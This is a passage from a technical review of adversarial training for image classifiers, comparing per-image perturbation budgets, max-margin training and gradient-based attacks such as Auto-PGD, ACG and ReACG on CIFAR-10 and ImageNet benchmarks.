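Balaji and colleagues did not measure within-image diversity, and there is little reason to expect their method to increase it. In each epoch, the method runs the same PGD search on an image at nearly the same radius as in the previous epoch. If the image's budget rose from 8 to 11 and PGD kept finding the same patterns, the average pairwise distance between its perturbations would grow by 37.5%, but only because the perturbations were larger.

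It is also unclear whether variety in budget size helps in itself. Adaptive budgets are both varied and matched to the images, so comparing them with a uniform budget can't separate the two effects. Training a model with the final budgets shuffled among the training images could show which one matters, because the budgets would still vary but would no longer match the images.

### Stopping early, or shrinking the ball

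Some later methods set each image's budget by its estimated margin. Another, calibrated adversarial training, adapts to the image by scaling the change separately at each pixel.

Friendly Adversarial Training, from 2020, uses the same perturbation budget for every image but shortens the search. PGD stops soon after the model first misclassifies the image. An image near the decision boundary gets a short search and a mild adversarial example, while a more robust image gets the full number of steps.

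The data-adaptive training of Yang and Xu goes back to changing the ball, but uses a different judge. Balaji's budgets depend on the answers of the adversarially trained model itself. Yang and Xu add a second classifier, the calibration network, which learns only from unchanged images. After each attack, they compute the gap s between the probability that this classifier gives to its preferred class and the probability it gives to the correct one. The next budget is

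ε_new = min( ε_max, (ρ / s) · ε_old )

where ρ is the gap they are willing to tolerate and ε_max is about 8. If ρ is 0.2 and the gap is 0.4, the budget halves. If the calibration network still prefers the correct class, the gap is zero and the budget returns to the maximum. Yang and Xu raise ρ from 0.05 to 0.3 in the course of training, so the examples are mild at first and stronger later.

Yang and Xu also plotted how far each method's training examples lie from the original images. Under standard adversarial training, the examples were all at the surface of the ball. With data-adaptive budgets, they were spread widely through it. To their surprise, the examples from Friendly Adversarial Training were also at the surface, despite the early stopping.

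The random start may explain this. If a search begins at a uniformly random point in the ball, at least one of the 3,072 values has almost certainly moved by nearly ε before PGD takes a step. The largest single change is then about ε however soon the search stops, so the histogram doesn't show whether early stopping makes the perturbations more varied in size. The ℓ2 length would be more informative, because at ε = 8 it is typically about 1.00 for uniform noise, compared with 1.74 for a change that moves every value by the full budget.

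### Budgets with softened labels

Customized Adversarial Training (Cheng and colleagues) changes both the budget and the label. Every image starts with a budget of zero. At each update, PGD attacks the image with a budget about 1.3 larger than the stored one. If the attack fails, the larger budget replaces the stored one, up to a maximum of 8; otherwise, the stored budget stays the same.

The label becomes less certain as the budget grows. Normally the training target gives the correct class a weight of 1 and all the others 0. Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for an image that the attack has pushed up to the boundary, where a perfect model would be undecided. They use

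target = (1 − cε) · (original label) + cε · (random weights that add up to 1)

with c = 10 and ε on the scale from 0 to 1. At the maximum budget, cε is about 0.31, so almost a third of the weight is distributed at random over the classes.

On CIFAR-10, the reported accuracy of a WideResNet was 93.48% on clean images and 73.38% under 20-step PGD at ε = 8. Accuracy fell to 61.88% when the attack used the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the scores of the classes directly. The gap of more than 11 points suggests that following the cross-entropy gradient is a poor way to find adversarial examples for this model. A second version, trained with a mixture of the two losses, had 89.61% clean accuracy, 73.16% under the cross-entropy attack and 71.67% under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

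There are good reasons to doubt these robust accuracies. The most robust model on the RobustBench list in 2026 reaches 75.28%, and it would be surprising if a WideResNet from 2020 came within two points of that. When Cheng and colleagues ran PGD for up to 500 steps, accuracy fell by only about two points, but extra steps don't help much if the gradient points the wrong way. They also tried examples transferred from ordinarily trained models, but these were too weak to be a good test, since a standard adversarially trained WideResNet still classified 85.84% of them correctly. The paper has no AutoAttack results.

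Softened labels can make a model look more robust under PGD than it is. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, applied uniformly softened labels to a model for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Accuracy rose from 52.88% to 66.20% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 38.44% under the stronger adaptive attack of Liu and colleagues. Lee and colleagues compare the effect to gradient masking, and they did not see it on their other datasets.

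Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of per-image budgets more directly in an ablation on a smaller network. Adaptive budgets alone and softened labels alone each made little difference to robust accuracy, and they reported a large gain only when the two were combined.

### Larger budgets for robust images

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, are mainly interested in the images that are hardest to attack. They begin with a linear approximation of the loss. If the loss is close to a straight slope within the ball, the worst point has a loss of about

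L(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖

where, for an ℓ∞ budget, the norm is the sum of the absolute gradient values. Images with a higher loss also tend to have larger gradients, so the same ε adds more to the loss of a vulnerable image than to that of a robust one. A robust image then makes a rather weak training example, unless it has a larger budget.

Their method needs no search for the budget. It computes

ε_i = 8 · exp(α · m)

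where m is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class, measured on the unchanged image. An image exactly on the boundary has m = 0 and a budget of 8. With α = 0.58, the budget is 14.3 for a completely confident correct answer and 4.5 for a completely confident wrong one. The budgets that actually occurred on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 ran from 4.6 to 14.1. For the first 80 of 110 epochs, though, every image has a budget of 4, because training at large budgets from the start is difficult.

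A second version replaces m with a measure of how far the other classes' probabilities are from the correct class's probability. This measure is never negative, so no budget falls below 8.

Fakorede et al. and Yang and Xu both report AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the table, each arrow goes from the result for standard adversarial training to the result for the adapted method in the same paper.

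| Method | What adapts | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly Adversarial Training | length of the search | 84.66% → 88.26% | 43.66% → 43.28% |
| Data-adaptive training | budget, up to about 8 | 84.66% → 88.31% | 43.66% → 44.32% |
| Vulnerability-aware, by probability gap | budget, 4.6 to 14.1 | 84.10% → 83.78% | 47.95% → 49.96% |
| Vulnerability-aware, by spread | budget, 8.1 to 14.5 | 84.10% → 83.56% | 47.95% → 50.01% |

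The two papers' standard models differ by more than four points under AutoAttack, which is more than any of the methods gained, so only the changes within a row are comparable. The two methods that only weaken the attack added almost four points of clean accuracy and changed robustness by less than one point. The two that strengthen the attack for robust images added about two points of robustness and slightly lowered clean accuracy. When Yang and Xu let their budgets go up to 1.25 times the usual maximum, accuracy under 20-step PGD also rose from 48.89% to 51.72%, while clean accuracy dropped from 88.31% to 86.93%.

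On a WideResNet, the probability-gap version raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.92% to 54.16% and clean accuracy from 86.21% to 86.82%. The clean accuracy improved because of the gentle first 80 epochs. Without them, clean accuracy was 84.39%, but AutoAttack accuracy was still 53.87%.

Fakorede and colleagues also varied α, which controls how unequal the budgets are. Making the budgets more unequal improved AutoAttack accuracy only up to a point. Accuracy was 51.67% at α = 0.1, where all budgets lie between about 7.2 and 8.8. It peaked at 54.16% at α = 0.58 and fell to 53.50% at α = 1.2, where budgets can range from 2.4 to 26.6.

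Raising α increases the average budget as well as changing the variety, because most training images have a positive m by that stage. Part of the gain could therefore come from training on larger perturbations, and Fakorede and colleagues did not report a model trained with that average budget for every image.

### The case against larger budgets

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing*, think that giving robust images larger budgets is a mistake. They tracked how much an attack raised the loss of each training image during standard adversarial training. Some images became very vulnerable while others became extremely robust, even though the average loss under attack was falling.

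For many of the robust images, the model kept its answer even after a change about 30 times the usual size, which left the picture unrecognisable to a person. Li and Spratling conclude that training has already made the model too insensitive to changes in these images, and that larger budgets would make this worse.

Their observation points to a weakness in any method that raises a budget whenever the attack fails. The model's answer can remain stable after the image has stopped showing the object, so the method can keep raising the budget past that point. However, Li and Spratling moved each image along a single direction PGD had found. The boundary may be much closer in another direction, so these results don't prove that the model is insensitive throughout a ball of that size.

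Their own method does the reverse of Fakorede's, penalising changes in the model's scores more heavily on vulnerable images. It reached 59.32% robust accuracy with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 without extra training data. That result also relied on a new form of data augmentation, so it is weak evidence about which images should get stronger training.

### Do hard images need smaller budgets?

Lee and colleagues study the other end of the scale. They use "hard" to mean hard to learn rather than hard to attack, so their hard images are the ones the model most often gets wrong during training. Many of these would probably get small budgets under Balaji's method.

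Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images shortly before the end of training. Robust accuracy under the attack of Liu and colleagues rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the easiest 10,000 instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

Their explanation is that the model can only memorise hard images at ε = 8. A model trained with the hardest 5,000 images could reach 100% robust accuracy on them. A model trained without them had 0%, although it did reasonably well on easy images it had never seen. Replacing the labels of the hardest 5,000 with random ones only lowered robust accuracy on the test set from 46.07% to 45.67%, so the correct labels had evidently contributed almost nothing to robustness.

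With ordinary training, a model learns about as much from hard images as from easy ones, but with adversarial training it learns less from the hard images as the budget grows, and very little at ε = 8. Lee and colleagues trained models on only the hardest 10,000 images and measured clean accuracy on the test set. Accuracy was 77.60% with ordinary training, and 45.47%, 32.17% and 19.92% with adversarial training at ε = 2, 4 and 8. Models trained on the easiest 10,000 images reached 78.46%, 75.66%, 69.65% and 61.63% in the same four settings.

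The benefit of removing hard images also depends on the budget. Removing the hardest tenth of the training set raised robust accuracy by 0.76 points at ε = 8 and by 0.68 at ε = 4, but lowered it by 0.34 at ε = 2. These results are consistent with hard images doing harm because their budget is too large. If so, giving them a smaller budget might be better than removing them, since they could still contribute to clean accuracy.

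The support for per-image budgets is indirect, though. In all of these experiments, every image in a training run had the same ε, so nobody tested a small budget for the hard images alongside a normal one for the rest. The method that Lee and colleagues recommend keeps ε = 8 throughout and softens the labels in proportion to difficulty. The correct class's weight falls from 1 for the easiest image to 0.5 for the hardest. This raised robust accuracy to 54.03%, more than removing images did, and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13%.

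They also ran a control that the work on budgets lacks, softening all labels equally by about the same average amount. This gave a robust accuracy of only 51.99%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from matching the softening to each image's difficulty.

Together with the results of Fakorede and colleagues, this suggests that hard images need gentler treatment, but not necessarily a smaller ε. Vulnerability-aware training gained as much accuracy under AutoAttack when ε never went below 8 as when it did. There is better evidence that shrinking the budgets of hard images improves clean accuracy, which rose by about four points on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of both Balaji and colleagues and Yang and Xu.

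## Max-margin training and the attack that searched more widely

Balaji and colleagues moved each training image's budget in small steps, depending on whether PGD succeeded. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, instead estimate how far each image is from the decision boundary and train on a point at that distance. They call the method Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training. In their own tests, their CIFAR-10 model looked slightly more robust than the models they had trained with fixed budgets. Later attacks found adversarial examples for hundreds of test images that those tests had counted as safe. (Budgets and lengths are again in units of 1/255, except where the text mentions ℓ2.)

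### The objective and its cap

For an image x with correct class y, Ding and colleagues define the margin as

d(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ subject to max over j ≠ y of z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) ≥ 0

where z_j is the model's score for class j. The difference of scores is negative while the model is right and reaches zero at the decision boundary. The change δ* that achieves the minimum is the shortest successful perturbation. If the model misclassifies the unchanged image, δ* is zero and so is the margin.

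MMA training chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σ over correctly classified images of max(0, d_max − d(x, y)) + β · Σ over misclassified images of J(x, y)

Here J is the ordinary classification loss and β sets the balance between the two sums. The model trains normally, without an attack, on images it gets wrong. Each image it gets right contributes the amount by which its margin falls short of the cap d_max. With d_max = 32, an image with a margin of 5 contributes 27 and one with a margin of 30 contributes 2. Images with margins above 32 contribute nothing, so training stops pushing the boundaries away from them.

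Standard adversarial training requires the model to withstand every change up to ε, whereas MMA's cap, d_max, sets no such requirement. An image whose margin never exceeds 5 still yields training examples at a distance of about 5, even if d_max is higher. Ding and colleagues therefore set d_max well above the budget they want the model to withstand.

### Why lowering the loss at the boundary enlarges the margin

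The margin is hard to optimise directly because it is the result of a search whose constraint depends on the weights. Ding and colleagues prove that one can instead find δ*, hold it fixed, and update the weights to lower the loss at x + δ*.

A case with one direction shows why this works. Suppose the score difference at distance δ from the image is

L(δ) = 0.5δ − 3

The loss reaches zero at δ = 6, so the margin is 6. Suppose an update lowers the whole line by 0.5, to 0.5δ − 3.5. The loss at the old boundary point is now −0.5, so the model classifies that point correctly, and the new boundary is at 7. For a small update, the margin grows by roughly the drop in the loss at the boundary divided by the slope of the loss there, here 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

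The exact version of this result requires a smooth loss, a smooth norm and a unique δ*. Most image networks and the ℓ∞ norm are not smooth. For these, Ding and colleagues prove the weaker claim that some change to the weights lowers the loss at δ* and that lowering this loss enlarges the margin. Both results apply to one image at a time, so an update that enlarges one image's margin can still shrink another's.

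Training at a fixed distance offers no such guarantee. Suppose the same image, with its boundary at 6, is used for training at ε = 8, where the loss is 1. If an update changes the loss at distance δ to (δ − 5)/6, the loss at 8 halves to 0.5. That counts as progress for standard adversarial training, but the boundary has moved in from 6 to 5.

Ding and colleagues generalise this for training on the score difference itself. Adversarial training raises a lower bound on the margin when ε is smaller than the margin, but only an upper bound when ε is larger, so the margin may shrink. Since margins start out close to zero, a large fixed ε should cause problems early in training. This happened at ε = 24, where clean accuracy was only 10.90%, hardly better than guessing. When they increased ε from 0 to 24 over the first 50 epochs, clean accuracy was 58.36%.

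### The line search

Nobody can compute the shortest successful perturbation of a neural network exactly. Ding and colleagues approximate it with PGD followed by a search along a straight line. For each correctly classified image, the algorithm keeps the length of the last perturbation it found and does the following:

1. Run PGD with the stored length as the budget, and keep only the direction of the resulting change.
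2. If the attack fooled the model, look for the boundary between the original image and the attacked one. If it did not, look further out along the same direction, up to a maximum length.
3. Halve the interval repeatedly, each time keeping the half in which the loss crosses zero.
4. Store the length at the crossing. If it is below d_max, train on the image at the crossing.

Suppose the stored length is 8 and PGD fools the model there. The search tests 4, where the model is right, then 6, where it is wrong, then 5, and so on. Ten halvings locate the length where the model starts to fail to within 0.01. The stored length can change a lot in a single epoch, whereas Balaji's budgets change by at most 0.19.

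The accuracy of the line search depends on the direction PGD finds. If the nearest boundary lies in another direction, the estimated margin is too large. The update then lowers the loss at a more distant boundary point, and the guarantee about the true margin no longer applies.

In practice, Ding and colleagues replace the score difference with a smoother loss,

log( Σ over j ≠ y of exp(z_j) ) − z_y

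This loss reaches zero when the correct class has a probability of one half, equal to that of all the wrong classes combined. No single wrong class can then be more probable than the correct one, so the training image sits on the decision boundary or slightly on the correct side of it. Like many of the images in Balaji's method, it may not be an adversarial example in the strict sense.

A model trained only on these boundary points had a very flat loss around each image, and PGD became less effective at finding the boundary. Ding and colleagues dealt with this by adding the unchanged images back to the training loss. For a correctly classified image, the final loss weights the unchanged version by one third and the boundary version by two thirds.

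### What Ding and colleagues measured

The robustness test was demanding for its time. For ℓ∞ budgets on CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues compared 32 models. They ran PGD against each model ten times from random starts, then tried the resulting examples on all the other models. An image counted as robust only if the model withstood all 320 attacks, ten made for that model and 310 transferred from the others. In the table, the number after each method is its fixed ε or its d_max.

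| Model | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 8 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% |
| PGD training, 16 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% |
| MMA, 12 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 24.07% | 11.45% |
| MMA, 20 | 86.56% | 66.92% | 46.89% | 29.83% | 16.55% |
| MMA, 32 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% |

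The MMA model with d_max = 32 had almost the same clean accuracy as PGD training at ε = 8 and was more robust at attack budgets of ε = 8 and above. PGD training at ε = 16 was even more robust at large budgets, but its clean accuracy was more than 15 points lower than MMA's. MMA was also much less sensitive to the choice of d_max than PGD training was to the choice of ε. Raising d_max from 12 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by about four points, while raising the fixed ε from 8 to 16 lowered it by 16.

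Ding and colleagues downloaded the published TRADES model, which was clearly more robust than any MMA model at ε = 4 and 8. They consider the two ideas compatible because TRADES changes the loss and MMA changes the distance.

To check whether the margins grew, they tracked 500 training images during ℓ2 training and estimated each margin with a 1,000-step attack that searches for the smallest successful change. PGD training with a fixed ℓ2 budget of 2.5 pushed some margins beyond 2.5 but left 37.8% of all margins below 0.05. MMA training with a cap of 3.0 left 20.4% below 0.05. This supports the idea that training with a fixed budget neglects the images nearest the boundary, although 2.5 is five times the usual ℓ2 budget, and a smaller budget might have neglected fewer images.

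Like learned budgets, MMA makes perturbation lengths vary across the dataset, and there is just as little reason to expect it to make the perturbations for any single image more diverse.

### A different result from AutoAttack

Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the MMA model with d_max = 32. Its robust accuracy at ε = 8 fell from the reported 47.18% to 41.44%, so at least 574 of the 10,000 test images had adversarial examples that the 320 attacks had missed. RobustBench lists the same 41.44%, with a clean accuracy of 84.36%, and places the model 84th of 99 on its CIFAR-10 list. The top-ranked model has 73.71%. (The model with the highest AutoAttack figure, 75.28%, comes second because a further attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.)

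Under AutoAttack, the MMA model also scores below the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which has 44.04%. But that network is much wider, so the comparison is not a fair test of the training method. A comparison with the PGD-trained models from Ding's own experiments would be fairer, but Croce and Hein's results don't include them.

The original 320-attack procedure was accurate for TRADES. It gave a robust accuracy of 52.92%, while AutoAttack gives 53.08% at a slightly smaller budget. The lead of TRADES over MMA at ε = 8 was therefore about twice as large as it had seemed.

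Ding and colleagues had also checked for gradient masking by running a gradient-free attack on the first 100 test images. It found no adversarial examples for the images on which PGD had failed. A typical sample of 100 images would contain about six that AutoAttack could break and the earlier attacks could not, so either the gradient-free attack was too weak to break them or this sample happened to contain very few.

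The component attacks give a better idea of what went wrong. The main one is Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein designed so that nobody has to choose a step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and halves them when progress stalls. Each move combines three quarters of the new gradient step with a quarter of the previous move:

zₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

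In a run of 100 steps, the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size η if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves η if the best loss has not improved since the last check and η was not halved at that check. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The long first phase explores the ball, and the later phases refine the best result.

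Auto-PGD can run untargeted, moving towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, or targeted, making a separate run towards each wrong class. The next table shows the MMA model's robust accuracy under each attack. Most of the runs use the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. This loss divides the score gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it.

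| Attack on the MMA model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack (random search) | 55.53% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted, DLR loss | 50.26% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted, cross-entropy | 50.12% |
| FAB, untargeted | 47.18% |
| 320 PGD attacks of Ding and colleagues | 47.18% |
| FAB, nine target classes | 42.47% |
| Auto-PGD, nine target classes, DLR loss | 41.74% |
| AutoAttack | 41.44% |

Targeting each wrong class in turn lowered the MMA model's accuracy under Auto-PGD by 8.52 points. The same change made a difference of 1.75 points on the model of Mądry and colleagues and 0.94 on TRADES. The targeted attack used nine runs and the untargeted one five, but the extra runs alone are unlikely to explain why the gap was so much larger for MMA. For the MMA model, many test images evidently had adversarial examples within the budget, in a class that the untargeted search didn't move toward.

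Per-image distances alone don't seem to cause the problem. For an MMA model trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.09%, only 0.09 points below the originally reported figure, and switching from untargeted to targeted Auto-PGD lowered it by only 0.44 points. On MNIST, the drop from the reported figure was 1.19 points, and targeted Auto-PGD was slightly weaker than the untargeted version. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model, PGD may have kept steering training towards one class per image while the boundaries with other classes stayed close, but nobody has tested this explanation.

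### The conjugate gradient attack

*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) tries to make a single untargeted search explore more widely. Its Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG) keeps Auto-PGD's rule for halving the step size, drops the momentum term, and replaces the gradient with a conjugate gradient direction.

The conjugate gradient method is a classical remedy for a weakness of steepest ascent. On a long, narrow ridge, the gradient points mostly across the ridge, so the search zigzags from one side to the other and makes little progress along it. The conjugate gradient method mixes each new gradient with the previous direction to cancel the zigzag. Writing gₖ for the gradient of the loss at step k and sₖ for the search direction, ACG computes

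yₖ₋₁ = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ

βₖ = ⟨−gₖ, yₖ₋₁⟩ / ⟨sₖ₋₁, yₖ₋₁⟩

sₖ = gₖ + βₖ · sₖ₋₁

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(sₖ) )

where the angle brackets are the inner product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). The first direction is simply the gradient. The formula for βₖ makes the new direction orthogonal to yₖ₋₁, the change in the gradient over the last step.

An example with two pixel values shows how ACG's result can differ from PGD's. Suppose the previous gradient and direction were both (4, 1) and the new gradient is (−1, 2), so the search has overshot slightly in the first value. Then y = (5, −1), β = 7/19 ≈ 0.37, and the new direction is about (0.47, 2.37). Both components are positive, so ACG raises both values. PGD follows the signs of the gradient, so it would lower the first value and undo part of its last step.

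Because only the signs of the mixture matter, a small change in it can reverse a full-size step in many pixel values at once. As a result, ACG's search points move farther from one step to the next than Auto-PGD's.

Yamamura and colleagues compared two attacks, ACG and Auto-PGD, on 64 defended models from RobustBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Both attacks maximised the same loss, the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class. With five starts each, ACG fooled more images than Auto-PGD on 63 of the 64 models. A single deterministic run of ACG did better than five runs of Auto-PGD on 49 models.

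Yamamura and colleagues evaluated only untargeted attacks, because targeted ones need more iterations. With ten classes, it is practical to target each one in turn, and the results for the MMA model show how many adversarial examples this can find. ACG is more attractive when there are too many classes to target them all.

### Changing the target class

Each step of an untargeted search in effect targets the wrong class with the highest score. The step raises that class's score, which usually keeps it in the lead. The search can therefore use all its steps on a class that it cannot reach within the perturbation budget, as in the one-dimensional example of Gowal and colleagues.

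Yamamura and colleagues found that the target class varied more during ACG's searches than during Auto-PGD's.

If this variety helps explain ACG's higher success rate, that would fit the results for targeted attacks, which improve on untargeted Auto-PGD by forcing it to try every class. The benefit would also resemble that of output-diversified starts, which move the scores in different directions before PGD begins. ACG does this during a single run instead, without using any steps for a new start.

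The evidence is correlational. Large moves could help in other ways, such as by carrying the search out of a region with misleading gradients, and a change of target class could be a by-product. Researchers could test this directly by running ACG with the target class held fixed and measuring how much of its advantage over a similarly restricted Auto-PGD remained.

### The Diversity Index

Yamamura and colleagues also wanted to measure how widely a search ranges as it goes along. Their Diversity Index is based on the most recent search points, ten in their experiments. Choose a threshold θ and link every pair of points whose ℓ2 distance is at most θ. (This θ has nothing to do with the model's weights.) For each point, compute the share of pairs of its neighbours that are also linked to each other. The average of these shares over all the points is the clustering coefficient C(θ). It is high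 when the points form tight groups and low when they form loose chains. The index averages 1 − C(θ) over all thresholds from 0 to M, where M reflects the size of the region:

DI = (1/M) · ∫ from 0 to M of (1 − C(θ)) dθ

Averaging over thresholds removes the need to decide how close two points must be to count as a group. If M grows in proportion to the budget, enlarging the ball and the pattern of points together leaves the index unchanged, so it also avoids the scaling problem of pairwise distances.

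Three points on an interval of length 4 show how the index differs from the average pairwise distance. Points at 0, 1 and 2 have distances of 1, 1 and 2, and points at 0, 0.1 and 2 have distances of 0.1, 1.9 and 2. The average is 1.33 in both cases.

The evenly spaced points have no links when θ is below 1. When θ is between 1 and 2, the middle point is linked to both of the others, but they are not linked to each other, so the middle point's share is 0. When θ is 2 or more, all three points are linked to each other and every share is 1. The uneven points have exactly two links only when θ is between 1.9 and 2.

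The formula gives no value for a point with fewer than two neighbours, because such a point has no pairs of neighbours to count, so the result depends on an additional convention. One option is to leave these points out of the average and set C(θ) to 1 when no point has two neighbours. The evenly spaced points then contribute only between 1 and 2, giving an index of 1/4 = 0.25, and the uneven points contribute only between 1.9 and 2, giving 0.1/4 = 0.025. Another common convention in network analysis counts the undefined shares as 0. Both sets then contribute from 0 to 2, and both have an index of 0.5.

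| Three points, M = 4 | Average distance | Index, undefined shares left out | Index, undefined shares counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0.1 and 2 | 1.33 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| Corners of an equilateral triangle | 1.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

The triangle is the most surprising case. All its links appear at the same threshold, so there is never a stage with only two. Under the first convention, it scores 0 however far apart its points are, as does any other set of equidistant points.

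How undefined shares are treated matters in a space of 3,072 dimensions, where independent random points are nearly equidistant. Mądry and colleagues found that the end points of PGD restarts were scattered across the ball. These points would have an index close to 0 if undefined shares were left out, but about their typical distance divided by M if undefined shares counted as 0. Readers therefore need to know which convention each paper uses before comparing index values.

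Comparing two attacks is safer, as long as both are scored in the same way. Yamamura and colleagues plotted the index during the search on three models. Both attacks searched widely at first and then concentrated on a smaller area. ACG had higher diversity early on, and Auto-PGD concentrated more strongly later. The researchers concluded that ACG's early exploration was responsible for its higher success rate.

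The index describes the path of a search, not the adversarial examples it returns. An ACG run visits more varied points than an Auto-PGD run but still returns one example per image. Neither the index nor the switching of target classes shows whether repeated ACG runs would give more varied examples for the same image.

### Larger moves and more directions

Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, noticed that ACG sometimes wastes its steps. The coefficient β was below 10 in some iterations but reached about 500 in others. When β is that large, the previous direction outweighs the new gradient when the two are added. If β is also positive, the signs of the sum hardly change, so the search keeps moving the same way.

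Their version, Rescaling-ACG (ReACG), compares the size of β with the average ratio of the gradient to the previous direction. If β is larger, ReACG recomputes it from gradients scaled to length 1 and uses the new value if it is smaller. ReACG also checks its step size later, first after step 43 instead of step 22 in a run of 100 steps, which lengthens the phase of large moves. This schedule is based on an automatic search for good settings on five CIFAR-10 models.

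Yamamura and colleagues tested ReACG on 30 models, ten each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with 100 steps from the original image. ReACG gave the lowest robust accuracy on 25 of the models when all the attacks maximised the plain score difference, and on 28 when they used the DLR loss. The table shows some of the robust accuracies for the plain score difference.

| Dataset and model | Auto-PGD | ACG | ReACG |
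|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.92% | 71.66% | 71.60% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble of two networks | 69.42% | 69.78% | 70.10% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 36.75% | 36.15% | 35.88% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 61.34% | 60.84% | 60.74% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 51.66% | 51.04% | 50.70% |

These 30 models include the leaders on RobustBench in October 2023, and even the better attack usually lowered their accuracy by less than one point more than Auto-PGD did. The ImageNet tests used 5,000 images, so ReACG's 0.10-point improvement over ACG on Swin-L amounts to five images.

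On the CIFAR-10 ensemble, the order reversed, and Auto-PGD was the strongest of the three. ReACG still succeeded on some images that Auto-PGD missed. Yamamura and colleagues suggest combining the two attacks, for the same reason that Croce and Hein give for AutoAttack.

The searches did become more varied, as intended. Rescaling moved successive search points farther apart, and ReACG visited more target classes than ACG. With ReACG, fewer images had only one target class throughout the run, and more had over two.

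On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ReACG was better than ACG up to about 200 steps, but ACG overtook it from 400 steps. On ImageNet, ReACG was ahead at every step count tested, up to 1,000. Yamamura and colleagues link the strong ImageNet results to the dataset's large number of classes, which gives a varied search more targets to find. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 but shows the same reversal, so the number of classes cannot be the whole explanation. The ImageNet tests also used different network designs and a perturbation budget half the size of the one in the CIFAR tests.

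In another follow-up from 2024, *Appropriate Balance of Diversification and Intensification Improves Performance and Efficiency*, Yamamura et al. found that restarting a search diversifies it only to a limited extent. Their Efficient Diversified Attack uses several kinds of search direction, several loss functions and several target classes. It outperformed other recent attacks on about 88% of 41 convolutional models and on all ten of the more advanced models. Since the attack combines these three kinds of variety, we can't tell from the overall result how much each contributes.

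A more elaborate search can be weaker than a simple one. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compares PGD with the Frank-Wolfe method, which avoids PGD's projection step by moving part of the way towards the point in the allowed region that lies furthest in the gradient's direction. The plain version of Frank-Wolfe lowered accuracy more than PGD and two refined versions did, on every model and dataset tested. The refined versions changed very few pixel values, which may be why they were weaker. The choice of search therefore affected the kind of perturbation as well as the success rate.

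ACG and ReACG were designed to attack models that are already trained. Yamamura and colleagues suggest that faster attacks could also improve adversarial training, but the experiments with ACG and ReACG don't include training. An obvious experiment would be to replace PGD with ACG or a targeted search in MMA training. If the MMA model is weak because PGD missed nearby boundaries with other classes, a search that switches target should find more of them and estimate the margin better. Such a search would take more computation if it ran once per class, so a fair test would give the PGD version the same number of steps.

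## Calibrated adversarial training: adjusting the change pixel by pixel

MMA training and the learned budgets of Balaji and colleagues both give each training image a single number, the size of its perturbation. Huang and colleagues use thousands of numbers per image. Their method, calibrated adversarial training, runs PGD in the usual ball and then shrinks the change by a different factor at each pixel. The main purpose is to avoid training on images whose true class the attack has changed. In an appendix, they suggest that this could also give more diverse adversarial examples than per-image budgets. (CIFAR budgets in this section are in units of 1/255, while MNIST budgets are on the scale from 0 to 1.)

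### Perturbations that change the true label

Adversarial training keeps the original label even if the change has turned an image of a bird into one of a deer. Papers on this problem often refer to an oracle, an imaginary labeller who is always right. In experiments, people do the labelling instead.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two kinds of failure. The familiar kind is a perturbation that changes the model's answer but not the true class. The second kind, which *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) calls an invariance-based adversarial example, is a perturbation that changes the true class but not the model's answer. A model that gives the same answer throughout a ball will fail in the second way wherever the true class changes inside that ball.

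To see how often this happens on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 test digits. For each one, they found the closest training digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to guide the change. They counted a success when more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new label. They succeeded for 21% of the digits at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. When people made the changes by hand, the success rates were 26% and 88%.

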